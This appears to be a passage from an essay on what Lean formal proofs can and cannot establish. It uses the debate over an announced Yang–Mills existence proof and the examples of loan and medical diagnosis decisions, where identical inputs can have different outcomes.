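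In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and presented this as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that the official problem description accepts a weak form of existence only if the author also proves further properties, and that OpenAI proved only the weak form. If the post is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the Lean proof is correct.

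A group of physicists has been reviewing this work. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), a later post on the same blog, says that their assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean statements match the claims in words. That check is necessary, but it leaves open whether those claims answer the prize problem. Someone has to compare the claims with the official problem description, which a kernel cannot do.

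### Why a loan or a diagnosis has no such proof

Lean would accept the lender's earlier argument that an applicant will repay because every borrower with a guarantor does. Its kernel cannot check whether that premise is true.

Without a premise of this kind, the lender cannot deduce that an applicant will repay. Suppose two past applicants submitted identical forms, and one repaid while the other defaulted. Any valid argument from the facts on the form to repayment would also prove that the borrower who defaulted had repaid. No such argument exists, so no model can find one, however capable it is. The same holds for a diagnosis if two patients can have identical scans and blood tests when only one has a tumour. A further test might tell the patients apart, but the rule connecting its result to the disease would come from observing other patients.

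A theorem about whole numbers differs from a loan decision because the definitions and axioms settle what counts as a whole number and how to add, whereas the application form leaves open whether a borrower will lose her job next year. Lean could prove that an approval follows the lender's written policy, if the policy is exact enough to formalise. The lender learns from its records whether people approved under that policy repay, and it can find out whether this applicant does only after it has lent her the money.
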